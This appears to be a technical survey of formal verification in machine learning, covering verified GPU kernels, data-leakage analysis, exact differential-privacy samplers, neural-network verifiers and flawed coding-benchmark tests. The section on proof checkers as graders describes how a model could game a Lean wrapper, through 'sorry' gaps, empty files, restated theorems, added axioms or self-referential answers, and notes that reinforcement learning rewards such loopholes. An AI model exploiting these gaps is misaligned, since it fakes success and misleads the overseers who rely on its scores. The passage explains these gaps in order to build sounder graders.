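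Chatterjee and colleagues also used KernelArmor in a loop in which Claude Opus 4.8 tried to write progressively faster kernels for 11 tasks. A new kernel could replace the previous best only if KernelArmor proved it safe. All 77 runs ended with a verified kernel, and on average these kernels kept 99% of the speed that the model achieved without this rule. Without the rule, only 12 of 77 runs ended with a kernel that KernelArmor could verify. Checking the kernels afterwards worked poorly, because 46 of those 77 runs had no verifiable kernel at any stage, and many of the others had only slow early ones.

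This is good evidence for pairing a checker with an unverified search. The model could try anything and use the error reports to see what to repair. However, a KernelArmor run took a median of 12 minutes, and in 13 of the 77 runs it rejected a noticeably faster kernel, most often because the check was inconclusive.

### Equality with a reference operation

A kernel can be memory-safe and free of races and still compute the wrong function. Volta, a tool by Driscoll and colleagues, checks for this by comparing an optimised kernel with a simple reference kernel. It runs both on symbols instead of numbers while checking for data races. If it finds none, a kernel gives the same expression in every order of execution, so Volta needs to try only one. The developers proved the central lemma behind this result in the proof assistant Agda.

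For the simple softmax kernel, the first output is

e^x₀ / (e^x₀ + e^x₁ + e^x₂ + e^x₃).

FlashAttention's version subtracts the largest input, M, from every exponent to avoid overflow. This multiplies the numerator and denominator by e^(−M), which cancels, so the two kernels compute the same function. Volta has its own procedure for deciding such equalities. In tests on individual outputs, the general-purpose solver Z3 handled the matrix products and convolutions, but it handled the attention kernels only when the equality was trivial.

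Volta verified matrix-multiplication kernels written by people, a compiler and Claude Code, several versions of FlashAttention, and an AI-written convolution that ran about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's. Each check took less than three minutes. Volta rejected three of the seven kernels in a well-known Nvidia tutorial on parallel sums because they rely on an implicit synchronisation that Nvidia no longer guarantees. It also found known races in two Megatron-LM kernels and passed both after their developers fixed them. Driscoll and colleagues chose these examples, so the results don't give a general success rate.

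Volta requires fixed array sizes and doesn't support square roots or kernels that branch on their data. It checks only the first block of each kernel and assumes the others behave the same way. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) adds that Volta can't compare a kernel directly with a PyTorch operation, and presents a related tool, DIRIGO, that makes this comparison. The paper projects that 58% of the programs in its tests could be fully verified in under an hour, while some would take up to 61,440 hours, or about seven years.

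*LARK* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2026) uses Lean to prove that a kernel matches its PyTorch reference. It defines each GPU instruction's behavior once, in advance. AI agents then break each new kernel into segments and write the proofs, which Lean checks. On the KernelCraft benchmark, GLM 5.3 produced fully verified kernels for ten of twelve basic operations, and Opus 5.5 did so for all five combined operations. LARK also verified nine of ten kernels taken at random from popular serving software, and found a new data race in the tenth.

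LARK models memory as unbounded, so it can't detect a kernel that writes past the end of an array. KernelArmor detects such writes but, unlike LARK, doesn't check what the kernel computes.

### Which arithmetic the equality uses

Volta and LARK compare kernels over the real numbers. This lets them accept useful optimisations such as FlashAttention, whose results differ slightly from the reference because of rounding, but it also makes them miss some serious faults. For example, Volta treats conversions between number formats as having no effect, so it would accept a kernel that discarded most of the digits in its values halfway through the computation.

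Overflow can slip past in the same way. The fractions

e^x / (1 + e^x) and 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

are equal for every real x. In 32-bit arithmetic e¹⁰⁰ is too large to store, so at x = 100 the first fraction becomes infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN, while the second correctly gives 1. A proof over the real numbers would let an optimiser replace the second with the first.

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) avoids this by proving equality in 32-bit arithmetic. A small compiler translates the kernel into a sequential program in Lean, VerCors checks that the kernel has no races, and an AI agent proves that the program matches a specification from TorchLean. The proof treats functions such as e^x as unknown, because the arithmetic standard recommends but doesn't require correct rounding for them. It can therefore use the fact that both sides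 call the same function, but not the rules for combining exponents, so it can't replace one of the two fractions with the other.

One study gave GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 the same 30 KernelBench problems, with up to five valid attempts at each, and verified a broad set of basic operations. A theorem that a new kernel matches its PyTorch specification carries over to a real run only if PyTorch and the kernel compute e^x identically, which may fail when one runs on a CPU and the other on a GPU. Requiring exact equality also limits speed, because a kernel that adds numbers in a different order from the specification generally isn't equal to it bit for bit. An ideal specification would permit reordering and limit the resulting error, but the worst-case bounds for long sums are often too loose for this.

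All these tools examine a kernel after someone has written it. Kuiper, a system for writing GPU code together with its proof, requires the programmer to prove the fully optimised version correct. *Source-to-Source Transformations for GPU Code Generation* (2026) describes OptiGPU, which reduces this work by letting the programmer prove a simple version correct and then optimise it through transformations of the source code.

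### What stays on trust

The fastest kernels often use cuBLAS for their largest matrix products. KernelArmor checks that the arrays have the right sizes and alignment for such a call, and assumes that cuBLAS itself is correct. Nvidia doesn't publish the source code of cuBLAS, so outsiders can test it or check its results but can't readily prove it correct.

Below the libraries, proofs depend on a description of the hardware. Volta works on PTX, the lowest level of GPU code that Nvidia documents. Other software then translates PTX into instructions for a particular chip, and the driver loads and starts the program. A bug in the translator or the driver could make the GPU run something other than the code in the proof. Zhang and colleagues tested their definitions of GPU instructions against real hardware, which is sensible but doesn't prove the definitions correct.

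A worn or defective circuit in the chip may also occasionally return a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call a silent hardware error or silent data corruption. No proof about a program prevents this, because the fault is in the hardware that runs it.

The effect depends on which binary digit goes wrong. In the 32-bit format, changing a single digit of the number 1 can turn it into infinity, 0.5 or about 1.0000001. Infinity soon spreads through the calculation and someone notices. The change to 1.0000001 looks like rounding and is usually harmless. A change like the one to 0.5 is harder to deal with because it can fall within the proved rounding bound. For a sum of 4,096 numbers close to 1, that bound is about 1, so a checker that allowed errors up to the bound would accept a sum in which one number had been halved.

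Engineers can set a tighter tolerance based on the errors they usually observe, but this risks rejecting some correct results. Fixed-order kernels make tolerances unnecessary, because if two chips of the same type run the same step and return different bits, at least one of them has made an error. Comparing the bits catches even the smallest fault, but it still requires a second run.

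## Data preparation and privacy noise

Rounding matters much less in data preparation, which mostly selects, copies and transforms rows. Engineers can state many of its requirements exactly. For example, a specification can require that no row of the training set has a record number that people have asked the company to delete. Another might require that each row of token numbers equals the tokenizer's output for the corresponding text and has the loss mask that a given rule assigns. A small verified checker can confirm either statement for each dataset before training.

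The deletion check would still pass a dataset that contains a copy of the deleted record under another number, and it does not remove the record's influence from models already trained on it. Convincing an outsider that a training run used the checked dataset also requires a cryptographic proof.

Other goals, such as making data representative or harmless, have no formal statement. A checker can confirm that no document contains a banned word, but this does not show that the documents are harmless.

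### Leakage between training and test data

Developers hold back some rows as test data to estimate how well a model will do on rows it hasn't seen. The estimate may be too high if the test data influenced training, a fault called data leakage. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, give an example with 200 rows of random numbers and random labels, where no model should exceed about 50% accuracy. The code picks the 25 of 10,000 columns that best match the labels before it splits the rows into training and test data. The chosen columns match the labels by chance in the test rows too, so the model scores 76%.

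In *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning*, Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković define code as free of leakage if changing any one input row can change the training data or the test data, but not both. Suppose a column holds 2, 4, 6 and 10, and the code divides every entry by the largest before using the first two rows for training and the last two for testing. The training entries are 0.2 and 0.4, and the test entries are 0.6 and 1. If the 10 were a 20, the training entries would be 0.1 and 0.2, and the test entries would be 0.3 and 1. Both sets change, so the code leaks. Splitting the rows first and then dividing each half by its own largest entry would satisfy the definition.

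This definition is stricter than normal practice. Engineers usually compute the scale from the training rows and apply it to the test rows, because they will have to scale new data the same way. A change to a training row can then change both the scaled training data and the scaled test data. Under this definition, that is leakage, although no information has passed from the test data into training. Yang and colleagues require only that training be independent of the test data, which seems closer to what developers want.

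### What the analysis tracks

Urban and colleagues built a static analysis, which examines code without running it. For each table in the program, it records the source file, the columns and a range of rows, and it flags the table if a function such as scaling or averaging has mixed information from different rows. It raises an alarm if the training and test tables might share entries, or if they come from the same file and either one is flagged. In one notebook, the last row of the training set was also the first row of the test set.

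The analysis has to cover every possible input file, so it uses approximations, which can cause false alarms. Urban compares this to rounding up the prices on a shopping bill. If four items cost €14.20 together but come to €16 when each price is rounded up to a whole euro, a shopper with €15 would wrongly conclude that she can't afford them. Rounding up would never lead her to think she could afford items that she couldn't. Similarly, if a program trains on rows 0, 2 and 4 and tests on rows 1, 3 and 5, the analysis records the ranges 0 to 4 and 1 to 5. These overlap, so it raises an alarm even though the two sets share no rows.

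Urban and colleagues tried the tool on 2,111 notebooks from Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions. Users can run the cells of code in a notebook in any order, so the researchers analysed 7,378 possible executions. The tool raised 27 alarms, and four data scientists at Microsoft judged 25 of them to be real leaks, spread over 16 notebooks. Both false alarms arose because two library functions share the name fit_transform. One rescales a column using all its rows, while the other only replaces labels with numbers, and the tool couldn't determine which one the code was calling. More than 99% of the analyses took less than a second.

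The proof that the analysis never misses a leak is on paper and covers a small language of table operations. The tool handles only part of Python. It doesn't track when two names refer to the same table, which happened in 0.5% of the notebooks, and it relies on a handmade list of the functions that mix rows. It may therefore miss leaks. The paper proof was still useful, because Urban and colleagues found several soundness faults in an earlier analysis while working on their own. That earlier analysis, described in *Statically Detecting Data Leakages in Data Science Code* (Subotić, Bojanić and Stojić, 2022), had not been proved sound in that paper.

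Yang and colleagues ran a similar tool on more than 100,000 public notebooks and reported leakage in nearly 30% of them, compared with under 1% in the Kaggle study. One likely reason is that they also count repeated testing. If a developer tries ten models on the same test data and keeps the best one, its score is probably too high because the developer used that data to choose it. They also made an exception for code that removes rows, which can leak information but is so common in data cleaning that reporting it would not be very useful.

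Neither tool detects leaks that depend on what the data means. For example, if photographs of the same patient are in both the training and test sets, the test is too easy even though the rows are different and the code is correct.

### Differential privacy

Published statistics can reveal facts about individuals. If a hospital reports 10 patients with a disease one day and 11 the next, anyone who knows that one new patient arrived in between learns that patient's diagnosis. Adding random noise to the counts helps hide this, and differential privacy is a precise measure of how well. A randomised program M is ε-differentially private if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and every set S of possible outputs,

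Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With a small ε, an observer can learn little from the output about any one person's record, whatever else the observer knows.

Suppose ε is 1, and the program adds an integer k to the true count, with probability proportional to e^(−|k|). These weights sum to about 2.164, so k = 1 has a probability of about 0.170 and k = 2 about 0.063. The output 12 therefore has a probability of about 0.063 if the true count is 10, and 0.170 if it is 11. The second probability is e (about 2.72) times the first. No output gives a larger factor, because changing the count by 1 changes |k| by at most 1. Summing this bound over the outputs in S proves the inequality.

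The code that draws k is a good candidate for a verified core, because it has an exact specification and tests can miss small errors in the probabilities.

### Holes in the noise

Programs often draw privacy noise from the continuous Laplace distribution as floating-point numbers. According to *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025), Mironov showed in 2012 that this could destroy the privacy guarantee. *Preserving differential privacy under finite-precision semantics* (2013) reports an independent discovery of the same problem.

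This happens because a floating-point sampler can't produce every number. A very crude sampler might produce only noise of ±0.2, ±0.5 or ±1.4. If the true count is 10, it can output 10.2, but if the true count is 11, that output would require noise of −0.8, which the sampler never produces. Anyone who sees 10.2 therefore knows that the count isn't 11, and no value of ε satisfies the inequality, because one side is zero and the other isn't.

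Real samplers have far more possible values but still have such holes. They typically take the logarithm of a random multiple of 2⁻⁵³, which produces some floating-point numbers and skips others. Floating-point numbers are also unevenly spaced. In an example from *Are We There Yet?* (2021), an interval of length 2⁻³² contains about 2¹⁷ of them just above 10 but only about 2¹⁴ just above 100. An attacker can therefore use the last digits of an output to work out which true answers could have produced it.

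A bound on rounding error is a poor specification for privacy noise, because a sampler can be accurate to 15 digits and still reveal the true count.

Mironov's remedy was to cut off very large values and round the final result. According to *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022), Google's libraries draw from discrete distributions and round to a fixed spacing. The paper also describes new attacks on existing libraries and a way to draw a true Laplace value rounded to the next floating-point number. Jin and others showed in 2022 that Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, is also vulnerable.

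### SampCert

Adding whole-number noise k to a count avoids the holes because it involves no rounding. However, the program still has to draw k with the right probabilities, which are multiples of powers of 1/e, and no floating-point number equals 1/e exactly.

A sampler can get exactly this probability using only whole numbers. It makes a series of random tries that succeed with probability 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The chance of at least n successes is 1/(n + 1)!, so the number of successes is odd with probability

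1/2! − 1/3! + 1/4! − 1/5! + … = 1/e.

To draw k, the program repeats the whole series until the number of successes is even, and counts the odd results that came before. This count is at least m with probability e^(−m). The program then chooses a sign at random, and starts again if it gets −0, because zero would otherwise be twice as likely as it should be. This takes about four tries on average, plus one or two coin flips for the sign, so exact sampling takes little computation.

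SampCert is a Lean library with verified samplers for discrete Laplace and Gaussian noise. It has more than 12,000 lines of proof, including proofs that the samplers follow the intended distributions and that programs built from them are differentially private. According to Reservoir's *SampCert* page, Jean-Baptiste Tristan is the principal developer, working with Markus de Medeiros.

Gaussian noise needs a different privacy definition. The weight of noise value k is proportional to e^(−k²/(2σ²)), where σ sets the spread, so moving from k to k − 1 multiplies the weight by e^((2k − 1)/(2σ²)). This factor has no upper limit as k grows, so no ε works for every output. SampCert therefore also covers zero-concentrated differential privacy, which bounds a kind of average over outputs, so extremely rare ones have little effect. SampCert's general notion of privacy covers both definitions, and its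 theorems give the total privacy loss of a program that uses several noisy results.

Amazon uses SampCert in AWS Clean Rooms Differential Privacy, which adds noise to the results of database queries. AWS lists advertising campaigns, investment decisions and clinical research among the subjects of these queries. The trusted computing base still includes whatever compiles or translates the Lean samplers for the service.

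### What the noise proof leaves out

Even perfectly sampled noise doesn't protect privacy adequately if there is too little of it. The right amount depends on the query's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change the true answer. If a query counts hospital visits and one patient may have made five, removing that patient can change the answer by 5. With noise designed for a change of 1, the probability of a given output could then change by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. SampCert includes some queries and their proofs, but for any other query someone has to work out the sensitivity and decide which rows belong to the same person.

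Privacy loss also adds up. Two answers with ε = 1 have a combined ε of 2, and someone who gets 1,000 separately noised answers to the same question can average away nearly all the noise. A service therefore needs a privacy budget, which is a limit on the total loss. A theorem can establish the total, but people have to choose the limit, and software outside the sampler has to enforce it.

The proof also assumes that the random bits are fair and independent. An attacker who can predict them can calculate k and subtract it. *Are We There Yet?* also investigates timing, another possible leak, which a theorem about the output's distribution doesn't cover. The sampler based on odd and even counts takes longer on average to produce a larger k, so someone who can time it precisely may learn roughly how much noise it added.

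### Private model training

Developers can also train a whole model with differential privacy, usually with DP-SGD. In each step, the software takes a random batch of examples, computes a separate gradient for each one, and clips any gradient longer than a threshold C, shortening it to length C. With C = 1, for example, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Adding or removing one example can then change the sum of the clipped gradients by at most C. The software adds Gaussian noise, scaled to C, to this sum and uses the result to update the model.

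A separate calculation, called accounting, gives the privacy loss of the whole run. Adding a fixed ε for each of 10,000 steps would produce a total too large to be useful. *Lap2* (2026) explains that the original DP-SGD method instead uses the moments accountant, whose total grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Random batches reduce the loss further, because each person's data is absent from most steps. Opacus, a PyTorch library for private training, typically uses a related method based on Rényi differential privacy, according to *Beyond Data Splitting* (2026).

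SampCert has machine-checked results for discrete Gaussian noise and for combining privacy losses, but DP-SGD needs other parts too. Reservoir lists samplers, theory and some private queries in the SampCert library, but no clipping or training loop. To use SampCert's noise, training software would also have to round the gradients to a grid, because the theorem is about whole numbers and GPUs normally add floating-point noise. Rounding can make a clipped gradient slightly longer than the clipping bound C, so the privacy proof would have to allow for that.

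Clipping is easy to prove correct over the real numbers, since multiplying a gradient of length g by the smaller of 1 and C/g gives a length of at most C. This establishes only privacy, and *Beyond Data Splitting* points out that clipping also biases the gradient. For example, two examples with gradients 3 and −1 have an average of 1, but with C = 1 the clipped average is 0, so the model stops updating. Certigrad's theorem that gradients are correct on average would therefore not hold for the clipped step.

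Random batches and privacy accounting involve harder mathematics, and a machine-checked proof would probably be most valuable there. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) presents a corrected analysis of DP-SGD, more than a decade after researchers began studying the privacy of gradient descent. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) analyzes one way of choosing batches, and its researchers used ChatGPT, Codex and Claude to help check their proofs line by line. Such checks may well catch mistakes, but they give no guarantee comparable to a proof kernel's.

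A correct privacy accounting formula may not apply to a particular training run. For example, the formula may assume that each example joins each batch independently with a fixed probability, while the data loader shuffles the examples and splits them into batches in order. The reported ε might then be too low, even if every sampler and formula had been proved correct.

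## Verified checks in model evaluation

Every evaluation involves a property that people want to test, a program that computes a score, and a conclusion that people draw from the score. For example, a developer might want to know whether a model can fix software bugs, run a program that counts how many of the model's fixes pass some tests, and conclude from a score of 80% that the model is ready to help engineers.

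A verifier can sometimes prove a mathematical property of a model, such as stability under small changes to an image. Engineers can also prove properties of the scoring program, because they can usually specify what it should compute. But the conclusion drawn from an evaluation is mostly a prediction. For example, there is no proof that a model that fixed old bugs in public projects will fix new ones in a company's private code.

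### Interval bounds

Suppose a tiny network takes one number x and computes scores for two classes,

a = ReLU(2x − 1) and b = ReLU(0.5x).

At x = 1 the scores are 1 and 0.5, so the network picks the first class. To show that it does so for every x between 0.9 and 1.1, a verifier can pass the whole interval through the network instead of a single number. Over this interval, 2x − 1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and 0.5x lies between 0.45 and 0.55. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The margin a − b is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.55 = 0.25, which certifies the claim.

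For x between 0.7 and 1.3, the same method gives a ≥ 0.4 and b ≤ 0.65, so the bound on the margin is −0.25 and the verifier can't certify the claim. The claim is still true, because the margin equals 1.5x − 1, which is at least 0.05 over this range. The interval method gives a looser bound because it combines the smallest a, at x = 0.7, with the largest b, at x = 1.3. The method is sound, since the margin is never below −0.25, but incomplete, since it fails to certify a true claim.

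One remedy is to cut the range into pieces. With cuts at 0.78 and 1.1, the three interval bounds are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.55, which together certify the whole range. Finding good cuts may take a long search, but checking them is quick. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) lists a set of pieces that covers the range, with a bound for each piece, as one of four types of certificate that verifiers produce.

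Interval bounds get looser with each layer of a deep network. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) split a verifier across two GPUs and used intervals for some intermediate bounds to reduce communication. On a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons, the final bounds differed by up to 792 from those of the single-GPU version. They were all still valid, but bounds that loose are unlikely to certify anything.

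### Linear bounds from unproved solvers

A verifier can do better by keeping each bound as a formula in x. In the small network, a ≥ 2x − 1 and, for positive x, b = 0.5x. Subtracting gives a − b ≥ 1.5x − 1, which is at least 0.05 when x is at least 0.7. This is the true minimum, because the formula accounts for both scores depending on the same x.

It gets harder when the input z to a ReLU may be either negative or positive, because no straight line matches the ReLU on both sides of 0. The verifier instead puts one line below it and another above. If z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then

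λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. A method called CROWN works backwards from the network's output, replacing each ReLU with one of these lines, until it has a linear formula in the original input.

The choice of λ can decide whether the proof succeeds. Suppose the margin is ReLU(z) − 0.5z + 0.1, with z between −1 and 3. Its true minimum is 0.1, at z = 0. The lower bound is −1.4 with λ = 0, −0.4 with λ = 1, and exactly 0.1 with λ = 0.5.

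A real network needs a slope for every such neuron, and a solver called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Nobody has to prove this search correct, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound and a bad choice only makes the bound looser. The solver can therefore send its slopes as a certificate to a small checker, which confirms that they are between 0 and 1 and recomputes the bounds.

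Even with the best slopes, the bounds are sometimes too loose to decide whether the property holds. A complete verifier then splits the problem into two branches, one where a neuron's input z is at least 0 and one where z < 0, so that the neuron's ReLU is exactly linear in each. With enough splits it always reaches an answer, but the number of branches can double with each neuron it splits. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin note, the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

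George and colleagues tested TorchLean on 30 cases from MNIST-FC, a standard set of problems about networks that classify handwritten digits. Plain interval bounds certified none, and linear bounds computed in Lean certified 6. An external α-CROWN solver found bounds good enough for 13, so at least 7 of those cases depend on trusting the solver.

The six checked cases are also not full Lean theorems, because the checker replayed the bounds in the processor's floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's proof kernel can't verify.

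In another test, George and colleagues used a classifier with a single linear layer from 64 pixels to 10 digits. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the Lean checker certified 318 as stable when every pixel changes by up to 0.02. Each check took about 0.03 milliseconds on this small model.

### Checking Marabou's proofs

Marabou, another verifier, searches for an input that violates the property. If it finds none, it returns only "unsat", as an SMT solver does, so users need a certificate to check the result.

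In the small network, a violation for x ≥ 0.7 would need a ≤ b. Both ReLUs are active there, so this would mean 2x − 1 ≤ 0.5x. The violation would have to satisfy

1.5x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −0.7.

Multiplying the second inequality by 1.5 and adding it to the first gives 0 ≤ −0.05, which is false, so there is no violation. The multipliers 1 and 1.5 are the certificate. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the checker must confirm that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel, and that the number left on the right is below zero. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities like this has no solution.

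Marabou also splits on ReLUs, so its full proof is a tree with a list of multipliers at the end of every branch. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits, and so the proof's size, can be exponential in the number of neurons.

The first experiments showed why the certificates are worth checking. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Marabou reported that 113 queries had no violation, but its multipliers failed the check at 77 branch ends. The overall answers turned out to be right, so only the evidence was faulty. The checker was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers, so it could also have made rounding errors.

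In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote Marabou's proof checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover and exact arithmetic. They proved that valid multipliers rule out a solution, that the two branches of a ReLU split cover every case, and that Marabou's rules for tightening the bounds on a ReLU are correct. They left for future work the theorem that would combine these results to show that a query has no solution whenever the checker accepts its proof.

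The new checker and the C++ checker both accepted every proof on 90 queries about a network that steers a robot. The new checker took about 106 seconds on average, roughly 2,000 times as long as the C++ checker's 0.05 seconds. Desmartin and colleagues expected exact arithmetic to be slower, but they attribute much of the gap to data structures they chose to make the proofs easier, so the new checker can probably be made faster.

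### A verified robustness certifier

Marabou has to run a new search for every image. Calculating once how fast the network's margins can change takes less computation. If the margin between two classes changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, then a margin greater than εL can't disappear when the input moves by ε.

Multiplying the maximum stretch of each layer gives a valid L. ReLUs never stretch a change. In the small network, the first layer turns a change in x into changes of 2 and 0.5 times its size, a stretch of √(2² + 0.5²), or about 2.06. Subtracting b from a can stretch this by another factor of √2, so L is about 2.92. At x = 1 the margin is 0.5, which certifies every change smaller than about 0.17. This covers the range from 0.9 to 1.1 but not the range from 0.7 to 1.3.

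In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) wrote a certifier based on this idea and verified it in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks programs against their specifications. They started from an unverified certifier by Klas Leino and others and found three ways to make it certify outputs that were not robust.

One bug was in how the certifier computed the stretch of a layer. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added a tiny constant to a vector's length before dividing by that length. In a layer with very small weights, the constant was larger than the length, so the computed stretch was far too low. Tobler and colleagues exploited this by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer in an ordinary digit classifier and doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. For image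 changes of size up to 1.58, the certifier then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust. Tobler and colleagues found changes within this limit that made the classifier mislabel 8,682 of the images certified as robust.

Another bug made the code certify any output whose scores were all equal. An input that produces such an output lies on the boundary between classes, so the slightest change to it can alter the answer. The third bug came from floating-point rounding, which could turn a small L into 0.

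A deeper problem in the design was that Leino and colleagues estimated each layer's stretch with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's matrix and measures how much it grows. The estimate approaches the true stretch from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small and a certificate that may be false. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which approaches the true stretch from above. Stopping it early only makes L too large, so the certifier accepts fewer images.

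Like Certigrad's proofs, the Dafny proof takes some standard mathematics as axioms, including a fact of linear algebra that Gram iteration relies on. The certifier uses exact fractions, so it has no rounding errors of its own. But the specification also treats the network's arithmetic as exact, while the deployed network will use floating-point numbers.

On a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, the certifier took 17 minutes to compute its bounds and then about 8 milliseconds per image. It certified 95.74% of the test images at ε = 0.3, 0.02 percentage points fewer than the unverified code. Attacks on the same model showed that the true figure is at most about 97.5%, so the proved bound is at most about 1.8 points too low. But the approach needs a network trained to keep L small. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, computing the bounds took 19 hours,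 and the model classified only 57.7% of images correctly. It was both correct and certified at ε = 0.141 on 35.95% of images, compared with 78.1% for the best unverified result, which used a more advanced type of model.

### From digit classifiers to language models

Tobler and colleagues' largest network, their CIFAR-10 network, has about 1.8 million parameters, and the MNIST-FC networks have at most about half a million. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model is nearly 18,000 times as large as the CIFAR-10 network, and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, is about 370,000 times as large.

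Tobler and colleagues' certifier supports only plain layers with ReLUs, and can't yet handle the constants that most networks add in each layer, such as the −1 in the small example. A language model also contains attention, softmax and normalisation, each of which needs its own bounds.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin reduced verifiers' memory use with techniques from distributed training. They stored each weight matrix in pieces on two GPUs and assembled it only when needed, which cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. When the verifier also split on ReLUs, most of the memory was used for the slopes of individual neurons, which this technique doesn't divide. Splitting also makes the number of branches grow exponentially, which more memory wouldn't prevent.

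Even with a fast enough verifier, it isn't clear what one should prove about a language model. A photograph still shows the same thing if every pixel changes slightly, but text has no equally natural notion of a small change. A verifier could bound the effect of small changes to the vectors that represent the tokens, but many of the changed vectors match no actual text, and a harmless rewording of the sentence may change the vectors far more than the bound allows. Nobody has a formal statement of properties such as "gives sound medical advice". Evaluations of language models therefore mostly score samples of the model's answers.

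### Proof checkers as graders

In a theorem-proving benchmark, the model gets a statement in Lean and earns a point if it returns a proof that Lean accepts. The same check can provide the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, a system for olympiad mathematics, this way.

A human or AI grader may give marks to a persuasive but wrong argument, whereas persuasiveness doesn't affect a proof kernel. The kernel also doesn't need a reference solution, so it can grade proofs of theorems that nobody has proved before. Unless the kernel has a fault like the one behind the Collatz "disproof", every accepted proof establishes its formal statement. A rejection is weaker evidence, because the proof may take the right approach and contain only one small error.

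False passes can still occur when the formal statement is wrong. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that n² − 4n + 5 is positive for every integer n, but the Lean version is about natural numbers. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so n² − 4n can't be negative, and adding 5 makes the result positive without the algebra the original problem requires. A benchmark author can also mistakenly include assumptions that contradict each other, for example that x lies between 0 and 1 and that x² = 2, which make any conclusion provable.

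Problems that require an answer can also be formalized in a way that lets the model avoid solving them. If the question is how many solutions an equation has, the formal version might require the model to supply a number and prove that it equals the number of solutions. The model could supply the expression "the number of solutions" and prove the equality in one step, because everything equals itself. Whoever writes the formal version has to require an explicit numeral to prevent this.

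The other source of false passes is the wrapper, the ordinary code that takes the model's reply, runs Lean and records the score. Lean lets people leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", which it reports as a warning, not an error. A wrapper that looks only for errors would pass such a proof. It would also pass an empty file, which compiles without errors because it contains nothing to check. If the model writes the whole file, it can also restate the theorem in an easier form, redefine one of the terms, or assume the result as an axiom.

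A well-designed wrapper keeps its own copy of the statement, confirms that the submitted theorem matches it exactly, allows only the standard axioms, and checks an exported proof in a separate process. The Lean community took similar steps with the Riemann proof. These rules are short and precise, so the wrapper would be a good candidate for a verified core. Its specification could require it to award a point only if the kernel accepts a proof of the stored statement from the permitted axioms.

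Loopholes matter more in training than in a benchmark. A loophole that a model uses once in 10,000 attempts hardly changes a benchmark score, but reinforcement learning rewards that attempt, which makes the model more likely to use the loophole again.

### A correct harness can run the wrong tests

Most coding benchmarks score answers with tests instead of proofs. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives the code and a description of an issue and writes a change. A program called the harness then applies the change and runs tests the model hasn't seen.

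The harness's obvious specification is to report a pass exactly when every listed test passes on the changed code. One could prove a harness correct against this specification, assuming the system underneath runs the tests properly. A company would also need a cryptographic proof to convince outsiders that it ran this harness on the model it named.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) shows how little such a proof would guarantee. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The rate among the other 362 problems is probably lower, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often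 failed.

Overly narrow tests were the main fault in 35.5% of the audited problems. One task was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, read type hints. The tests import a function, get_annotation, whose name does not appear in the task description. A solution that reads the hints correctly but gives this function another name fails before the tests start.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that nobody had asked for. For example, a problem from the algebra library SymPy describes one bug in nthroot_mod, which solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p). The function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The tests come from a change that fixed this bug and two other issues, so models often fixed the bug correctly and still failed.

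A verified harness would have failed all these correct solutions, every time and exactly as specified.

Replacing the tests with a formal specification would help in some cases. For nthroot_mod, one could require that, for every x from 0 to p − 1, the list of solutions contains x exactly when xⁿ and a leave the same remainder on division by p. This covers all inputs and doesn't depend on the names the programmer chooses. But someone still has to decide which values of p to include. One of the other two issues concerned non-prime values of p, so a specification that includes them would be too broad in the same way as the tests. A formal specification for the diagram tool would be much harder to write.

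Tests can also be too weak. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. In some tasks, the tests cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while a review led by AI agents did so in 4.1%. Because the benchmark produces both false passes and false failures, one can't tell whether the overall score is too high or too low.

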